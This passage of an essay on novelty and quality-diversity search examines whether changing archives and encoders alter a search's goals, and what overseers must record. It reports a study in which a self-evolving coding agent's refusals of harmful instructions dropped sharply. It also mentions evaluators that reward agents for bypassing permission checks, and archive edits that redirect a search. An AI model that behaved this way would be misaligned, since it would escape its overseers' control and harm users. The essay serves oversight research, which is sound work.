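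In both tasks a program replaced the human judge and always chose the solution whose true position was closer. This gives the updates a fixed standard, which AURORA lacks. When QDHF's descriptor changes, one can check whether it now agrees with the judge more often, in which case the change is a correction. The judgements need not all be correct, since QDHF with 20% of them reversed still outperformed the version fitted only once to correct judgements.

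Real people may not judge difference by a single standard. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method that asks people to pick both the most similar and the most different pair among three solutions, and reports better results than QDHF on robot tasks. It leaves how to handle people with different preferences to future work. If the people judging change during a run, the standard may change too.

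### Models as judges

For image generation, Ding and colleagues replaced the human judge with DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of 20,000 sets of three images. QDHF's images were further apart on average than the best of a random batch (0.517 against 0.405), but DreamSim also measured these distances, so QDHF was scored on the same measure it had used in its search. A study in which human raters compared sets of images without knowing their origin is better evidence. In that study, 66.7% of responses rated QDHF's set as more diverse and 24.8% the other set.

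A language model can judge things that are harder to compare, such as tasks described in words. In 2024 Faldor, Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI-EPIC, which invents training tasks for simulated robots. A language model proposes a task and writes the code for it. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive and uses a language model to judge whether the new one is interesting in comparison. If not, it discards the task. Otherwise, a robot tries to learn the task, and the system records in the archive the task and whether the robot succeeded.

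The language model's weights can stay the same throughout such a run, but its answer depends on the archived tasks in its prompt. A proposal to jump over a box might pass when the archive contains only walking tasks and fail once it contains five kinds of jump. This change is archive-driven because, in the notation r(x; A, d), the model takes the place of the fixed measure d and the retrieved tasks are part of A.

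A growing archive can only lower a candidate's nearest-neighbour novelty score, but this judge offers no such guarantee. New entries can push other tasks out of the prompt, and the language model might then accept a proposal it rejected earlier. Its answers can also vary for the same prompt. Researchers could measure both effects by submitting the same set of proposals several times with each of several archives. Replacing the model with a newer version during a run would be a further change, comparable to retraining an encoder.

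ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin published in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. It converts each new program into a vector and compares this with the vectors of earlier programs. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful. This lets ShinkaEvolve reject near-duplicates before running them. As with a fixed novelty threshold, a program that exceeds the similarity threshold will continue to exceed it as long as the set of earlier programs only grows. But the language model's decision can change in either direction when the comparison changes.

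The Darwin Gödel Machine, presented by Zhang, Hu and colleagues in 2025, manages without a measure of difference when it selects parents. Its archive holds coding agents that modify their own code. The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

where p is the share of test problems the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. Suppose neither of two agents has offspring yet. One solves 50% of the problems and has a weight of 0.5, and the other solves 40% and has a weight of about 0.27. After the better agent has produced one working offspring, its weight falls to 0.25, and the weaker agent becomes the more likely parent.

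This preference can reverse even though the rule contains no descriptor and both agents perform as before. The rule also doesn't detect duplicates, so an agent with no offspring gets the full bonus even if its code is almost identical to that of an agent with twenty.

### What a fixed measure leaves out

Behaviours with the same descriptor always have the same novelty, so a frozen descriptor permanently excludes any kind of difference it does not encode. For example, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to describe generated portraits by age and hair length. An unusual background adds nothing to a portrait's novelty unless it affects one of those two scores.

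*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies QD search to sounds, notes that hand-designed descriptors may miss important relationships and that descriptors from trained classifiers can inherit the biases of their training data.

*Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* tested how much a fixed descriptor restricts what a search finds. The experiments used Lenia, a simulated world like the Game of Life but with continuous values, in which simple local rules produce complex patterns. The researchers ran the same search ten times with each of five fixed descriptors, examining 5,000 patterns per run. Each descriptor consisted of eight numbers. Three were designed by hand, and two came from autoencoders trained in advance.

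Every search found a wide variety of patterns as measured by its own descriptor, but little variety as measured by the others. One descriptor recorded the frequencies in an image and was meant to capture texture in general, but the search that used it produced only vertical stripes of different widths. Freezing a descriptor keeps its formula fixed, but doesn't ensure that it measures what its designers meant by "different".

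An encoder that the researchers kept training during the search was also biased. Its features stopped changing after 200 patterns, so it was in practice fixed. The search found many kinds of compact, self-contained pattern but little variety among patterns that spread without limit, such as spirals and stripes.

### Many descriptor spaces instead of one

The same paper proposes HOLMES, a method that freezes old measures and adds new ones. It starts with a single autoencoder. When its reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES freezes this autoencoder, divides its patterns into two groups, and fixes the boundary between them for the rest of the run. Each group gets its own autoencoder, which can reuse features from the frozen one while it learns what distinguishes the patterns in its group. These autoencoders can split in turn. After 11 splits there are 23 autoencoders, of which 11 are frozen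 and 12 are still learning.

Once a space is frozen, the distance between any two patterns in it stays fixed, so the broad divisions are permanent. But the search picks its targets in the spaces that are still being trained, where distances can change.

Splitting also redirects the search. By default, HOLMES chooses among the current groups with equal probability, so if there are three groups, each receives a third of the search effort. When one of them splits in two, the two new groups together receive half the effort, and the other groups drop to a quarter each. This shifts the effective objective towards the group that split, even if no distance has changed.

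HOLMES found more variety than random exploration among both compact and spreading patterns, although its autoencoders together had less capacity than the single large one. A user can also steer the search. In a test with a simulated user, the search paused after each split so the user could score the groups, which took about six clicks each time. This scoring further increased the variety in whichever kind of pattern the user preferred. The researchers measured variety with the fixed descriptors that agreed best with a human evaluator, in 98% of cases for compact patterns and 92% for spreading ones.

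Because the method freezes its boundaries, a poor early boundary stays in place for the whole run. The paper lists this rigidity among its limitations.

### A broad measure with a changing summary

*AutoQD* (2025) starts with a much broader description of behaviour, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The algorithm samples states and actions from the policy's runs, passes them through random wave functions known as random Fourier features, and averages the outputs to get a vector, the policy's embedding. The paper proves that the straight-line distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

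Once the algorithm has drawn the wave functions, they don't depend on the archive, so the distance between two policies is fixed, apart from sampling error. But the embedding is too long to serve as the descriptor of a typical QD algorithm, so AutoQD extracts a few dimensions that capture the main ways policies vary.

The policies in the sample determine which variations count as the main ones. If the policies differ mostly in u early in the run and mostly in v later, refitting the short descriptor would cause the same reversal as in the earlier two-coordinate example. The full embedding would stay fixed, so at each refit researchers could check how well distances under the short descriptor match distances between full embeddings. This would show whether the new descriptor is a better summary or just a different one.

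### Freezing the range of possible behaviours

Bendib and colleagues freeze the model that produces the behaviour and let the user choose the measure. The model, called a behavioural foundation model, is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of recorded behaviour. A latent code, which is a vector of 50 numbers, selects what the agent does. The QD algorithm searches over these codes instead of the roughly 20,000 weights of an ordinary control network. The descriptor and the grid are also fixed, so the reward for a given code changes only when the archive changes.

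They tested this on 18 tasks in four environments, with five runs per method and 200,000 trials per run. On walking tasks, the method had a modest advantage over algorithms that search the weights directly. On the hardest tasks, where a robot must cross a maze or move a cube, those algorithms scored close to zero, while searching the latent codes still produced large and varied archives. A compact space alone was not enough for this, since DDE-Elites, which learns one from its own archive, fell short of the pretrained model.

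The drawback is that if no code produces a certain behaviour, its cell stays empty however long the search runs, even though the descriptor could register the behaviour and the rule would reward it. Bendib and colleagues call this a "hard ceiling". This limit depends on the training data. Recordings of random exploration led to better archives than recordings of experts, which cover a narrower range of behaviour.

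Bendib and colleagues suggest getting past this limit by training the model further during the search. That could make new behaviours possible, but the same code might then make a robot act differently before and after an update. The fitness and descriptor stored with each code would be out of date, and the algorithm would have to run every elite again to find out which cell it belongs in.

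## Does a shifting effective objective mean that the system's goals have changed?

The effective objective is a ranking of candidates, and a change in ranking is not obviously a change of goal. At least three things in a QD run could have a goal: the designer who wrote the scoring rule, the search process that applies it, and the individual solutions in the archive, such as robot controllers.

### Designer, search and solution

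Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, make a similar distinction for open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. The designer has an ideal objective, which usually includes doing no harm. The algorithm has explicit incentives, which are the pressures that drive selection. Solutions that can learn also have agent incentives, which are whatever they in effect pursue. In ordinary optimisation, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which pressures will lead to good results. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach the end of a maze may reward only novelty.

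The results so far concern the search process. A growing archive changes neither the designer's wishes nor a stored robot's controller, which never receives the robot's novelty score.

Conversely, individuals can pursue new things while the rule stays the same. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of biological evolution, which has always favoured survival and reproduction but produced humans who use birth control. They see benefits in this as well as danger, since they think most of what people find worthwhile depends on humans no longer simply following evolution's incentives.

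A stored solution with a memory can change its behaviour during use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on a language model before and after it had collected strategies from earlier tasks. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This memory is an input to the agent, whereas the archive in novelty search is an input only to the selection rule. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the safety implications of such memories as largely unexplored. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists as a core risk that an agent's goals and values may drift away from what humans intended. Changing novelty scores are not evidence of such drift, because they affect which agents are selected and don't change the agents themselves.

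### The case that the goal stays the same

Someone who says "I want a sloop" may have a particular boat in mind, or may want what the philosopher W. V. Quine called "relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* calls these the specific and unspecific readings. It also describes a driver in an unfamiliar car park who is looking for the exit, but not for any particular one. If a barrier blocks one exit, the driver can head for another without changing goals.

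On the unspecific reading, novelty search seeks whatever lies far from what it has already found. The most novel of the three candidates in the corridor was first the one at 9, then the one at 5, and then the one at 3. Two similar statements about this run need to be kept apart:

- At every stage, there is a candidate that is the most novel, and selection favours it.
- There is a candidate that selection favours at every stage.

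The first is true and the second is false. Anyone who thinks that the goal stayed the same takes the first to describe it.

Philosophers also distinguish between *de dicto* (about the description) and *de re* (about the thing) readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives an example involving time, "The shortest spy was not a spy." Read *de dicto*, the sentence is a contradiction, because it describes a past moment at which the person who was then the shortest spy was not a spy. Read *de re*, it is about the person who is now the shortest spy, and it is true because nobody is born a spy. Similarly, the candidate at 3 was once the least novel of the three but ended as the most novel.

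The distinction also applies to verbs that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as "need". A thirsty person who thinks H₂O is rat poison may want water and not want H₂O, but still needs H₂O. Yet according to the encyclopedia, a sports team can need a better coach without needing any particular one. So even if only a mind can want something under a description, a search can "seek the new" in a thin sense that requires no beliefs, because its rule selects whatever meets a certain condition.

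A harder problem is deciding how abstractly a goal may be described. Every search can be described as favouring whatever its current rule ranks highest, even if a programmer replaces novelty with speed halfway through the run. If that counted as a goal, no search could ever change its goal. The description "far from the archive, as measured by stopping position" is more informative, and it stays true when only the archive changes.

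Retraining AURORA's encoder changes how distance from the archive is measured, so AURORA's goal is constant only if we describe it as "far from the archive, by whatever measure the encoder now provides". This description still excludes a switch to speed, but even someone with a complete list of the search's discoveries couldn't use it to tell which of two candidates the search favours.

### New to whom?

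"New" also needs an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it produces. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product made at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

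E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E is the expected value. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. The system must also be learnable, which means that seeing more of its history always lowers the expected error. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse can't understand them, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them.

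In this definition the observer's knowledge grows, but the loss function ℓ stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose ℓ in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's products, invent others, and call the system open-ended because of them. The observer's knowledge corresponds to the archive and the loss function to the descriptor, so novelty search with a hand-made descriptor fits this scheme. AURORA's encoder would break the requirement, because the algorithm trains it on the search's discoveries. An outside observer with a fixed loss function could still judge whether an AURORA run keeps producing new things, but that wouldn't show which behaviours the run was rewarding.

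### The case that the goal changes in the sense that matters for control

An overseer who knows the novelty formula, the value of k and the descriptor, but not the archive, can't tell whether selection will next favour robots at the near end of the corridor or the far end. So a constant description of the goal is little help to someone who has to prevent harm.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems lack the stabilising objective of conventional reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward function gives people a basis for expecting behaviour that earns high rewards. Without such an objective, they argue, guidance that worked earlier may stop working, and an earlier finding that the system was aligned with human values may no longer hold.

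Their formula for the failure of such a check has one product with an expected alignment loss below some limit and a later product above it. But a search with a fixed fitness function can also produce a harmless solution and then a harmful one, so this failure doesn't require a shifting objective. A shifting objective adds a different problem because it can make earlier comparisons out of date. Under a fixed fitness function, an overseer who has checked that a dangerous behaviour ranks below a safe one can rely on this for the whole run. In novelty search, the safe behaviour may become common and then rank below the dangerous one.

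An overseer can still make some predictions from the written rule. If archive entries are permanent, no score against the archive will rise. Under the rule of MAP-Elites, preferences will not reverse as long as the grid stays fixed. Sheth and colleagues contrast fixed objectives with systems that have none, which leaves out such intermediate cases.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but can't specify the products. Their proposed test of control requires novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The corridor shows why this could be hard. Suppose a stairwell lies beyond 8, and the overseer keeps every robot that falls into it out of the archive and the population. With robots at 0, 1, 2, 4.5 and 5.5 in the reference set, a candidate at 9 scores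 4.0. Adding more robots below 4.5 lowers the scores of candidates near them but doesn't change this score. The forbidden region keeps scoring high because the robots that enter it are never recorded in the archive. Even if the overseer never lets a fallen robot reproduce, robots just short of the edge score well, and their mutated offspring keep going over it.

One remedy would be to add markers for the forbidden behaviours to the reference set without using them as parents. Markers at 8.5 and 9.5 would lower the score at 9 from 4.0 to 0.5, and the score at 7.5, near the edge, from 2.5 to 1.5. Sheth and colleagues make a similar suggestion in general terms, proposing a novelty measure that also accounts for how close a candidate is to a safety limit.

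### Swapping archives and encoders

In one thought experiment, two runs of novelty search use the same corridor and descriptor, with k = 2 and the archive as the only reference set. One run's archive holds robots at 0, 1 and 2, and the other's holds robots at 8, 9 and 10. The first run gives a candidate at 3 a score of 1.5 and a candidate at 7 a score of 5.5. The second run gives them 5.5 and 1.5. If someone swaps the archives, each run will score candidates exactly as the other did before.

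If two stamp collectors swapped albums, they would also swap lists of missing stamps, and nobody would say that either had acquired a new goal. This supports the view that archive-driven change leaves the goal the same. But the swap also shows that anyone who can edit the archive can redirect the search without changing the scoring code. For example, two false entries at 7 would reduce the score there to zero.

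The swap exchanges only which behaviours selection favours in each run. Each run still breeds from its own parents, so it may be unable to produce the behaviour that selection now favours. If the algorithm also counts the population in the reference set or adjusts its entry threshold during the run, the swap would have to include them too.

In the second experiment, two AURORA runs receive the same archive, including the raw sensor data, but keep their own encoders. They can still rank candidates in opposite orders, as the encoders that recorded u and v did in the earlier example. Each encoder depends on the solutions it was trained on, including some that have since left the archive, so the run's history is stored in the measure as well as in the archive. The runs resemble two stamp collectors who have identical albums but sort them differently, one by country and the other by colour, and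 it is natural to say that these collectors want different collections.

Whether the disagreement lasts depends on how the algorithm trains the encoder. Principal component analysis uses only the current data, so if both runs recomputed it on the shared archive, they would agree after one update. An autoencoder that continues from its old weights may retain the effects of its earlier training for longer, as Grillotti and Cully's maze experiment suggested.

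In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) recommend two kinds of comparison for AI systems that modify themselves: holding the evaluator fixed while the system's experience varies, and rescoring the same candidates under different versions of the evaluator. They define "evaluator drift" as a change in the criteria a system uses to judge its updates. Retraining AURORA's encoder fits this definition, but adding a robot to the archive does not, because it changes the verdict without changing the criterion.

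Gong and colleagues also warn that a fixed evaluator can be biased. If it rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks and ignores whether the agent bypassed a permission check, it may favour unsafe changes round after round. So an overseer can have good reason to stop a search even when they know exactly what it favours.

### What an overseer would have to record

To reconstruct what a search favoured at generation 300, an overseer needs every input to the rule as it stood then:

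- the version of the scoring code, including k, the distance function and any entry threshold in force
- the archive, and the population if it counts towards novelty
- for MAP-Elites, each elite's fitness and the boundaries of the cells
- for AURORA, the encoder's weights and the raw sensor data for every solution in the archive.

The overseer needs the raw data because one encoder's descriptors can't be compared with another's. Without the data, the overseer couldn't rescore an old archive with a new encoder, and so couldn't distinguish shifts in the objective caused by changed descriptors from those caused by the archive.

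If archive entries are permanent, the overseer can recover every earlier archive from the final one and the date each entry was added. Otherwise the overseer also needs to know when entries were removed. The population changes every generation, but its descriptors take up little space: 100 individuals with two coordinates each produce 200,000 numbers over 1,000 generations. An AURORA run on the default schedule updates its encoder 54 times, so the overseer would keep 55 sets of weights, including the initial one. If a language model judges novelty, the record should include the exact model version, the full prompt with the retrieved examples, and several answers to each prompt, since the answers can vary.

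Sheth and colleagues think the state of an open-ended system is hard to reproduce, partly because the system has no explicit training objective and partly because researchers can't easily recreate the feedback it received from its environment. The first reason doesn't apply to the algorithms discussed here, whose rules are written down. The second matters less for rescoring old candidates, which requires only their recorded descriptors or sensor data. But the behaviour of a candidate that no one has yet run may depend on an environment that no longer exists.

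Gong and colleagues also recommend a provenance graph, which links each version of a system to the versions and data it came from. Such a graph would help explain how a solution got into a QD archive, but the overseer doesn't need it to calculate what the rule favours.

None of these records shows what the search will favour next, because that depends on which offspring mutation produces. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time and then splitting it into copies that continue with different random numbers, to see how far they diverge. An overseer could score the same set of test behaviours in each copy and compare the rankings. If the rankings are still similar after 50 generations, the recorded state can be used to predict the effective objective that far ahead. If they differ after five, the overseer would need to check the effective objective more often than every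 five generations.
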